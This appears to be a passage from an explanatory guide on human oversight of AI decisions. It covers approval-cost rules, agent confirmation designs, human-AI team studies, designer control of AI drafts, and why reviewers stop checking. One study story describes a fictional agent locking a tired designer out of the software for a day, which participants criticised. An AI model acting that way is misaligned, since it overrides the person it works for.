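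Now suppose the AI also files each payment under a heading in the accounts, such as "travel" or "equipment". It is right just as often, the clerk needs the same 18 seconds to check, and correcting a wrong label costs £1. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.02 × £1 = 1.5 pence but cost 10 pence, so the AI should file the payment and let someone correct the label later. With these values of p, r and c, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about £6.67.

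Reversibility affects the rule through L. If people can undo an action and they notice a mistake early, the only loss is the time spent finding and fixing it. If wrong labels stay in the accounts until they distort a tax return, £1 is too low a value for L, even though changing a label takes seconds.

When the stakes are high, an approval step can satisfy the rule even if the reviewer catches very few errors. For the payments, asking would break even if the clerk caught just one error in a hundred. Satisfying the rule is therefore no evidence that the step works well. The same numbers are more useful for deciding how much time the reviewer should have. Each payment carries an expected loss of £10, so every percentage point added to the catch rate is worth 10 pence per payment. Giving the clerk three minutes instead of 18 seconds would cost another 90 pence per payment, and would pay for itself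 if it raised the catch rate by more than nine points.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz had derived a more general rule for LookOut in 1999. It compares the expected utility of each thing the program can do, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by how likely that outcome is. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user does not)

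Doing nothing and asking the user have similar formulas. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the best choice changes where the lines cross. This typically happens at two values of p. The software should do nothing below the lower value, ask between the two, and act above the higher value.

The rule for when to ask can be rearranged to give the upper threshold, which means the AI should ask as long as p is below 1 − c / (r × L). For the payments this threshold is 99.97%, so asking is worthwhile until the AI makes fewer than one error in 3,750 payments. For the labels it is about 87%, well below the AI's 98% accuracy.

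LookOut's users were asked what they wanted, and their answer normally settles that question, so the catch rate is close to 1. The clerk, however, has to judge facts about deliveries and bank accounts, and can be wrong.

This affects the lower threshold much more than the upper one. Suppose the AI can also hold back a doubtful payment until somebody sorts out the invoice. Holding it costs £100 in late fees if the payment was correct and nothing if it was wrong. With a clerk who never misses an error, showing the payment is better than holding it when p is above about 0.1%. With a clerk who misses a quarter of the errors, that threshold rises to about 56%. The clerk's fallibility is therefore a reason to keep the most doubtful proposals off the approval screen, because the clerk will approve some that are wrong.

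Horvitz also let the values depend on the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the software should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, so the software can act when it is less sure. Users took longer to turn from a long e-mail to their calendar than from a short one, so LookOut waited longer to make its offer when the e-mail was long. A question can therefore burden the user in ways that wages don't measure, and that burden can change within a minute.

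### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is that reviewers also reject correct proposals. If f is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects and F is the cost of each such rejection, the condition becomes:

**r × (1 − p) × L > c + f × p × F**

Under the earlier assumptions of a 1% false rejection rate and a cost of £100 per false rejection, this adds 98 pence to the cost of asking about a payment. The original AI should still ask, because a request costs £1.08 and prevents an expected loss of £7.50. For the improved AI, which makes one error in 400, a request prevents an expected loss of 94 pence. That is more than the 10 pence of wages, so the AI should ask under the simple rule, but it is less than the full cost of £1.10, so the AI should not ask once false rejections are included.

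The rule also doesn't account for how requests affect one another. A clerk who must approve 400 labels as well as 400 payments will probably check the payments less carefully, so requests that look harmless on their own can lower the catch rate for more important ones. Someone who applies the rule to each action separately could end up with more prompts than any person could handle.

Averages can also hide differences between payments. An average loss of £500 may combine many small slips with a rare payment of £80,000 to a fraudster, and the clerk may be good at catching the slips but bad at catching the fraud, because the fraudster has made it look normal. It is better to apply the rule separately to groups of payments, such as those to new suppliers or to changed bank accounts. The AI's confidence can help form the groups, but only if the AI is wrong more often when it is less confident.

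Expected values also treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million as a loss of £1. A small company that could not survive losing £1 million has good reason to ask anyway. It also has good reason to ask when losses would fall on other people, since it may be tempted to leave those losses out of L. And the rule covers only one of the four reasons for human control, catching errors.

### How agent products grade their requests

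Makers of AI agents usually decide how much to involve the user based on the type of action. OpenAI did this with Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, and with its successor, ChatGPT agent, that July. Both agents asked the user for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as e-mail, Operator required active supervision and paused if the user left the page or stopped responding. When a site needed a password or card details, it handed the browser back to the user to enter them. Both agents were meant to refuse certain high-risk tasks, including bank transfers.

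These measures address different problems. Confirmation suits an action that does its harm at one identifiable step, such as the click that places an order. In a mailbox, almost any click might expose or delete something, so it makes more sense to have a person watching who can stop the agent. Handing back control lets the user enter a password without revealing it to the agent, which is useful even if the agent would type it flawlessly. Refusal is for actions that the developer considers too risky even with the user's approval.

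Supervision is the hardest of these to enforce. Software can detect an open page and mouse movement, but not whether the person is paying attention to what the agent is doing.

Products also differ in how finely they grade actions. Mistral's Work asks for approval before any change to an outside system, whether it is correcting a label or e-mailing a customer. By the rule above, many of those prompts aren't worth the interruption. But Mistral cannot know how much a label matters to each customer, so asking by default is reasonable if users can turn off the prompts they don't need.

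Grading actions by type gives a rough estimate of L and almost ignores p, so the agent asks about the hundredth identical order just as it asked about the first. The estimate of L can also be far off, because deleting a spare copy of a file and deleting the only copy are the same type of action. LookOut asked only when it was unsure, which was a better way to decide when a question was worth the user's time, though it handled only one kind of action.

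### Whether a person and an AI do better together

The rule assumes that the reviewer improves on the AI's work. Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together can test this assumption. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. To combine the comparisons, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

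On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On the outcomes the experiments measured, it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two. This matters for approval steps because in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

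The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed the people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments with the same interface, an AI classified both hotel reviews, as genuine or fake, and photographs of birds with 73% accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
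|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits the numbers.

The kind of task also mattered. The person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work combines parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI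 can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

Approving payments is a decision task, and the AI may already be better at it than the person, so this evidence suggests it is one of the less promising places for a human reviewer. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students with no experience of the task. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two does better alone is also a demanding test. A company may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better, and when luck affects both scores, the higher one tends to have benefited more from it.

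Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

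The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI on its own. It shrank to 0.20 in size when the team removed eight unusual experiments, but remained clearly negative. Humans checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies now give results in the same direction. More capable AI has not made the combination better than its stronger member, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since a better AI also raises the standard that the combination has to beat.

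Dividing the work looked more promising. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had given people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not establish cause and effect, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

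A sensible division of the payments work would have software compare every invoice with every earlier one, which no clerk could do in 18 seconds. The clerk would telephone a supplier whose bank details have changed, or ask the warehouse whether a delivery arrived. If 15 payments a day needed such a check, the clerk's two hours would allow eight minutes for each. The other 385 would go out without approval. With the costs assumed above, including those of false rejections, skipping approval would be justified if the AI got fewer than about one in 340 of those payments wrong.

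## Keep the designer in charge when AI drafts the design

Design work seldom has a single right answer, unlike the clerk's payments, which the company either owes or doesn't. Suppose the invented company asks a designer for a web page where suppliers can send in their invoices. Dozens of pages would work, and the choice depends on the company's priorities, such as whether it would rather save its suppliers time or catch mistakes early. For the designer, being in control means that the finished page reflects those priorities.

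Approving or rejecting a finished design may come too late to keep the designer in charge. If the designer types one sentence into an AI tool and gets back a complete page, the AI has already decided everything the sentence left open. For example, it may have required suppliers to open an account before they can send anything. A designer who is looking at the colours and layout may approve the page without noticing that this was a choice. Rejecting the page can stop a bad design, but it does not produce the one the designer had in mind, and the next draft can rest on the same assumption.

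### What designers want to decide themselves

In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals in the UK to imagine working with an AI agent. Each went through story cards about a team designing a hiking app with a fictional agent called Idy. Many cards described a difficulty and asked what Idy could do about it. Some also had a flap hiding a possible answer, which participants criticised after giving their own. In one of these stories, Idy locks a tired designer out of the software for a day.

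Participants readily gave the agent chores such as sorting files, writing up meetings and keeping track of versions. Some also wanted it to offer counter-examples and new directions. From the interviews, the researchers built a framework for dividing authority and applied it to three stages of a project:

| Stage | Designer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the client wants | Asks the questions, has most of the creative control and is responsible overall | Listens and writes summaries |
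| Organising sources of inspiration | Stays in the background and makes sure the result is in order | Does the sorting and decides when to involve the designer |
| Combining the sources into new ideas | Leads the work | Offers alternatives and brings back forgotten ideas |

The right balance also depends on how much pressure the designer is under. One participant, called Julia in the study, would let the agent suggest anything while she was exploring, but not once she had a plan to carry out.

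Participants wanted to make the final decision themselves. They doubted that an AI had the taste, empathy or cultural sensitivity to make creative choices. They also expected it to miss much of what a team says in discussion. "Dylan" would not trust it to merge several people's ideas, because it would not capture the "soft conversations" that the ideas came from.

Dylan's objection supports giving the designer some control over how an AI merges the ideas, as well as the final decision. If the AI merges them without knowing why one of them mattered, the designer can reject the result but still has to redo the merging.

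These are opinions about a tool that does not exist, and people may act differently with a real tool and a deadline. Seven of the ten participants were researchers by job title, and only two had "designer" in their job titles.

### How much control earlier systems gave

Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, examined 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 about systems in which a person and an AI create something artistic together. They sorted the systems by what the person can do about the AI's contributions:

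- **No control (28 papers).** The person cannot change or remove what the AI adds. In one drawing program, the person and the AI both add lines and neither can erase any.
- **Limited control (16 papers).** The person chooses within bounds that the AI sets, for example from five ways to continue a story.
- **Full control (18 papers).** The person can change or remove anything the AI adds. Users of one songwriting system can accept, edit or reject the lyrics and melodies it suggests.

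The first group is less concerning than it sounds because it includes systems for improvised music and dance, where performers can't undo what they have just done. The counts also describe research prototypes from before 2024, so they are weak evidence about the tools designers use now.

Singh and colleagues conclude that high user control increases satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. They recommend making all outputs editable and letting people choose among the AI's suggestions or approve its actions. Their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it comes from individual studies rather than a comparison of the three groups. In one study, 8 of the 16 people who tried a mood-board tool said they liked that the AI left decisions to them. In another, writers who had the final edit felt more ownership of the text.

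By this definition, a system gives full control if the user can delete or alter what it produced. An AI that turns one sentence into a finished, editable page would qualify, even though the designer took no part in the choices behind it. So it also matters when the designer can step in.

### Correct the AI's assumptions before it draws

The designer's first chance to direct the AI comes before it drafts anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes the Proactive Co-Creator, a Google DeepMind prototype for making pictures, stories and videos. When a user asks for a picture of a cat's party, the program first displays a diagram of what the picture will contain. Solid borders mark the things the user mentioned, and dashed borders mark what the AI has added, such as a patio. The user can edit any of these items and the relationships between them, such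 as who is hosting the party.

The program also asks three questions at a time, each with several possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI. A separate setting controls how freely the AI adds things. At the middle level it might add a party table, and at the highest level a disco ball. Before the program generates anything, the user can compare the revised instructions with the original ones.

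Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it for half an hour. They then rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change:

| What participants rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency (feeling in control of one's actions and their results) | 4.09 |
| Control over the creative process | 3.89 |
| Ownership (feeling that the work is one's own) | 3.22 |
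| Authorship (willingness to claim public credit) | 2.75 |

All eight participants thought the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One said the questions had exposed assumptions and details they hadn't thought through. But the study had no comparison group, participants compared the tools from memory, and five of the eight worked in AI research or engineering.

Questions can also lead people away from what they wanted. One participant picked from the AI's options at every step and, by the end, no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Choosing from a list of AI-written answers is limited control in Singh's sense, even if the user can edit everything else. Other participants found it hard to describe a visual style in words, so the AI still made some of the most important choices in a picture.

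### Build the design in stages or edit it together

Other tools let the user step in while the design takes shape. *LEGOUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a user interface in five stages: requirements, layout, interactions, relations between the parts, and style. At each stage, the tool lists its decisions as short statements, such as that article cards should react when the pointer passes over them. The user can accept or reject each statement or add new ones, and later stages build on what remains. The tool also records whether each statement came from the user's prompt, the AI's inference or a later edit.

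Fifteen students, researchers and developers, most of them beginners with AI design tools, compared LegoUI with Bolt and Claude Chat, which produced a whole interface at once for them to edit. They rated LegoUI highest for control, while Claude Chat averaged 2.96 out of 5 on the same questions. One participant noticed that every "Continue reading" link led to the same placeholder page, and fixed this by stating in the specification that each link should lead to its own page.

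In a separate test, participants rated anonymous interfaces from five tools and gave 23 of the 45 first-choice votes to LegoUI's. The researchers had generated these interfaces themselves, so the participants' control cannot explain the preference. The preference may instead reflect better drafts from working in stages.

Stages also create more work. Several participants felt overloaded with information, and two preferred Bolt. Participants could easily judge whether a page needed a search bar, but found it much harder to judge a written statement about how several pages or components should relate. Users gain little from seeing such a statement early if they accept it without being able to picture its effect.

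*DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for ordinary users who need an interface for a task, such as planning a trip to Barcelona. The AI lays out the trip as a row of cards, and the user might drag "find accommodation" ahead of "plan daily itinerary", set a budget with a slider or filter for a type of room. The AI uses each of these actions as a hint about what to find and show next. The user therefore steers it largely without writing instructions, and has no list of decisions to approve.

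Twenty-four people tried three tasks in both DuetUI and Stitch, a Google tool directed by conversation. They rated their sense of control at 3.86 out of 5 with DuetUI and 3.33 with Stitch. With DuetUI, they also spent less than half as long on prompts and went through about seven rounds of exchange per task, compared with two in Stitch. Xu and colleagues report that DuetUI improved efficiency, but participants only felt more efficient, and their total time per task did not differ significantly.

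Participants tended to let the AI lead at first and made more of the adjustments themselves later, much as Julia said she would. But some felt compelled to follow the AI's reasoning, and one compared its more insistent behaviour to that of an impatient customer service agent. Because the AI also learns from clicks, someone who opens a listing out of curiosity may steer the design without meaning to. Participants rated DuetUI only 3.08 out of 5 for predictability, though they rated Stitch lower.

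### Accept, edit or discard the finished draft

In many commercial tools, the user describes a design, receives a finished version, and only then can keep it, ask for changes or start again. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this approach with 14 people, mainly students and young adults. Each participant noted ideas for improving Apple's or Google's health app, then described them to Figma Make, an AI tool that turns written descriptions into working screens.

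Participants liked the results, and some said the tool had understood ideas that they could not put into words. On average, they rated their agreement that the AI helped them express their ideas at 4.21 out of 5, and that they felt in control at 4.29. The control score is much higher than the 2.96 for Claude Chat in the LegoUI study, although both groups were editing finished drafts. The tools and questions differed, but LegoUI's testers may also have rated Claude Chat lower because they had a more controllable tool to compare it with.

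Participants used less control than the tool offered. Each new version took between two and ten minutes, so several participants combined their changes into fewer prompts. One had wanted to show how various health measures were related but settled for steps and weather because another prompt would take more time. Participants often adjusted the first draft and kept its structure, even though they were free to start again.

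They also overlooked what the draft did not show. They ranked privacy third among six design values, ahead of autonomy and trust, yet nobody asked for a privacy feature. Bhat and colleagues suggest this is because privacy depends largely on settings outside the main screens. A designer reviewing a finished invoice page could miss the compulsory supplier account for a similar reason, especially if the tool shows the page as it looks after sign-in.

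### How a draft narrows later ideas

Designers may keep the first draft because of waiting times. They may also keep it because of design fixation, the tendency to repeat features of an example they have seen, even when trying to avoid them. Researchers had described design fixation by 1991, long before generative AI.

Bhat and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and other researchers on the use of AI-generated images for inspiration. People who saw the images showed more fixation than a baseline group and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some seemed to have shifted their fixation from the original example to the AI's images.

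AI tools have improved greatly since then, but that does not obviously prevent fixation, which comes from how people respond to examples. Better drafts could even make it worse. Earlier research that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite found that designers hold on more strongly to concrete ideas than to abstract ones, and today's tools can produce a working interface from a few sentences.

The 2026 health-app study gives mixed evidence of fixation. Three participants designed chatbots, and all three ended up with message bubbles, suggested questions and a box for typing. One of them had tried to avoid this by giving Figma Make a reference picture and asking for a navigation bar that turned into a text field, but the tool kept the standard layout and changed only a label. When the same participant rejected a progress bar for tracking menstrual cycles, however, the tool proposed four alternatives,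 which led to a design the participant "wouldn't have actually thought of". Participants' charts also varied widely. The similar chatbots do not prove fixation, because no group worked without AI and people may expect chatbots to look alike anyway.

A sensible precaution is to sketch some ideas before prompting and then ask for several rough drafts rather than one polished one. Participants in the story-card study preferred rough images for early ideas and detailed ones for the final choice. Bhat and colleagues also suggest comparing several versions of a first prompt before refining any of them. Wang and Pushkarna built their tool to keep the AI's first version from setting the direction, but they did not measure whether its users had more varied ideas.

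### Feeling in control and having control

Bhat and colleagues found that participants' sense of control depended on whether the result matched their intentions, even when the AI had made the choices. One participant was delighted when the AI added sections on recovery and unusual activity that they hadn't requested. Another wanted the app to adjust exercise goals for holidays and illness, but objected when the AI added a "move goal multiplier" to do this, saying it should have asked how to adjust them.

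A high rating for control can therefore mean either that the person directed the work or that the AI guessed well. Wang and Pushkarna acknowledge that felt agency is not a reliable measure of how much someone contributed. They set out to study the feeling, so their 4.09 rating does not measure how much of the result the participants determined. Bhat and colleagues add that once a design is finished, it can be hard to tell which features the person wanted and which came from the AI.

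Agreeing to an AI's draft is arguably enough to keep the designer in charge, but only of the features the designer noticed. An art director can choose from other people's sketches and still produce a campaign that expresses the art director's vision. Similarly, a designer who examines an unexpected feature and keeps it for a good reason has made a real decision. However, seeing the draft may have caused fixation and changed which alternatives the designer could imagine.

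A better test, based on the tracking condition for meaningful human control, is whether the design would have been different if the designer had wanted something different. The participant who asked for an unusual chatbot and received a standard one lacked that kind of control. The participant who was delighted with the extra sections may have lacked it too, since their wishes never conflicted with the AI's choices.

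The feeling still matters because it affects whether people regard the work as theirs. One user of the Proactive Co-Creator felt no ownership of AI output at all, partly because a logo in one of the results reminded them of the human work used to train the model. Another felt like the author regardless. Wang and Pushkarna also cite a 2026 study by He in which automated help reduced people's sense of ownership when they made music with AI, especially among experienced musicians.

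The designer of the invoice page can check whether they are actually in control by writing down what matters before seeing a draft, then asking the AI for something it would not normally produce and seeing whether it complies. A record of where each feature came from also helps. LegoUI keeps one, and Bhat and colleagues recommend that researchers save the history of prompts and drafts for the same purpose. If the record shows that the AI added the compulsory account, the designer can decide whether suppliers need one.

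## Know why reviewers stop checking

A designer who misses the compulsory account and a clerk who misses a changed bank account have both approved something they did not look at. Reviewers stop checking for several reasons, seldom laziness, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, more time helps a clerk who is rushed, but not one who has forgotten what a proper invoice looks like. A manager therefore has to find out which cause applies, and each affects reviewers' behavior somewhat differently.

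### Too many identical prompts

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out not to matter, which psychologists call habituation. Of the clerk's 400 prompts a day, 392 should be approved, so clicking "approve" without reading is right 98% of the time. Nothing on the screen marks the other eight. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for routine decisions and do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task when an unusual payment requires it.

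Some of the better evidence comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one, and repeats of the same reminder also lowered acceptance. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, so the number and sameness of prompts seem to matter more than how long people have been seeing them. The clinicians habitually dismissed reminders, whereas the clerk habitually approves, presumably because those responses let them get on with their work.

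The time a clerk spends on unusual payments is a better sign of habituation than a general drop in review time. A skilled clerk still slows down for a new supplier or a large sum, while a habituated one spends the same three seconds on every payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but a clerk who is getting better at the job would produce the same pattern.

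### Seeing the AI's answer first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming their own tends to stay close to it. This is called anchoring, and it can affect someone who is alert and trying hard. A clerk who has read "£7,300" on the approval screen may read a smudged digit on the invoice as a seven when they would otherwise have read it as a one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

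These figures show that experts are susceptible, but not how often this happens in a hospital. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. No patient depended on the ratings. The ten correct suggestions at the start also make it hard to separate anchoring from ordinary trust in an adviser with a good record. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

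An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result suggests that a payments screen that highlights suspicious invoices in red may lead the clerk to check the others less carefully.

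Warning people does not reliably solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. Despite the training, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training reduced the effect.

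A manager can check for anchoring by giving the same 50 invoices to two clerks and showing only one of them the AI's proposals. If that clerk makes the same mistakes as the AI and the other does not, the proposals are the likely cause. Time spent per invoice would not reveal anchoring, since an anchored reviewer may still take a long time and check carefully.

### Too little time, and the Cigna case

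Suppose a proper check takes the clerk one minute. In two hours the clerk can check 120 of the 400 payments, or 30%. If nothing on the screen indicates which payments are wrong, the catch rate cannot exceed 30% however hard the clerk tries, so the 50% and 75% rates assumed in the earlier calculations are impossible.

The best-known example of such a shortage concerns the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a report by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a system called PXDX. The software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna would not pay for given the diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denials. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds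 on each.

Those figures imply that doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials, an average of just over a second each. But a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once. A doctor who does this decides on the whole batch without judging any patient's claim individually, so the average doesn't show how long a doctor looked at each claim.

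Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool without any AI, sped up payments to doctors for common, inexpensive procedures, and could not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The first point is a fair correction to accounts that treat this as a story about AI. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment can still be billed, and none of the three points shows that a doctor considered the claims. Cigna members sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of their case and let the rest proceed. The judge was deciding only whether the members had alleged enough to sue, not whether the allegations were true.

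Haste only partly explains the case, because the company had organised the work so that nobody needed more time. A manager can test whether time is the problem by comparing busy days with quiet ones. If the clerk opens more invoices and finds a larger share of the errors when there are only 150 payments, the clerk is able and willing to check but doesn't have enough time on busy days.

### When agreeing is the easier choice

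Reviewers may notice an error and approve it anyway. Objecting can mean filling in a form, taking a call from an annoyed supplier, or talking to a manager who wants the queue cleared, while approving causes the reviewer no trouble that day. Nevada's benefit referees and the clerk with a bonus for finishing by noon would both face this choice.

Reviewers may also defer to their employer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI, then interviewed 13 of the participants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. Thirteen volunteers describing their own conduct are weak evidence, but a reviewer who thinks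 this way will not stop an AI whose errors suit the company.

Incentives differ from the other causes because the reviewer knows about the error. A clerk under this kind of pressure can name some payments they had doubts about if a manager asks and promises no consequences. Rejections should also rise when the manager abolishes the form, or fall as the noon deadline approaches.

### Reviewers who disagreed without correcting the AI

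In the experiment itself, reviewers did not simply approve whatever the AI recommended. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" one used neither.

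In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more money.

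Participants took little notice of the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The table shows how well the applicants they chose performed and how well the AI's choices would have performed.

| Task and adviser | Participants' choices | AI's choices |
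|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The lending figures are units repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are correct sums. The AI's advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the models on applicants outside the training data.

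The discriminatory advice still affected participants' choices. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, they chose fewer Italians, and the preference for women shrank. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that this AI introduced a bias against women, but their detailed results show that bias only among male participants. The fair AI removed the overall gender bias but did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

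*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) likewise reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so the study is not proof that people approve whatever an AI proposes. It does show that frequent disagreement is not evidence of checking, because participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A manager who saw only their override rate might have thought they were exercising independent judgment.

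The set-up made good oversight almost impossible. Participants saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used, so they had no separate information to help them catch its errors. They also never learned how their choices had turned out. The professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others, so asking reviewers how carefully they check is a poor way to find out.

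### Rare errors and Bainbridge's ironies

The clerk gets a wrong payment about once every 15 minutes with the original payments AI, but only once a day with the improved one, which makes one error in 400. Each error becomes harder to catch, because people stop looking for something they almost never find.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people have trouble supervising machines. The paper discusses chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch for trouble. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 for the claim that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they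 are. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

The half-hour limit does not apply exactly to the clerk, who has to click every 18 seconds, but clicking is not so different from copying numbers into a log. If the clerk has stopped paying attention, catches will fall faster than errors. Over 20 working days the improved AI would propose about 20 wrong payments, and a clerk who catches 50% of errors should stop about ten. A month without a catch would be alarming, but the daily record would look the same if the AI had made no errors, so the manager can only tell the difference if someone finds the missed errors another way.

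Bainbridge also argues that operators must take over when the machine fails, using skills they no longer practise because the machine does the work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, but after a few years of watching automatic controls, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Their knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

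Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to intervene suddenly has no such preparation and must act on what little information is immediately visible.

Bainbridge also described monitoring itself as an impossible task. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and more precisely, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

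The first generation of supervisors may hide the problem because they once did the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack that experience. A clerk who matched invoices to purchase orders for ten years before the AI arrived will spot things that a clerk hired last month won't. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

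The argument fits approval steps imperfectly. Bainbridge's operator takes over a process that is already running and may have seconds to act, whereas a payment waits until the clerk decides. Bainbridge also observed that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An approval step could free its reviewer from time pressure, but a company that allows 18 seconds per payment removes most of that advantage.

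### Endoscopists with and without AI

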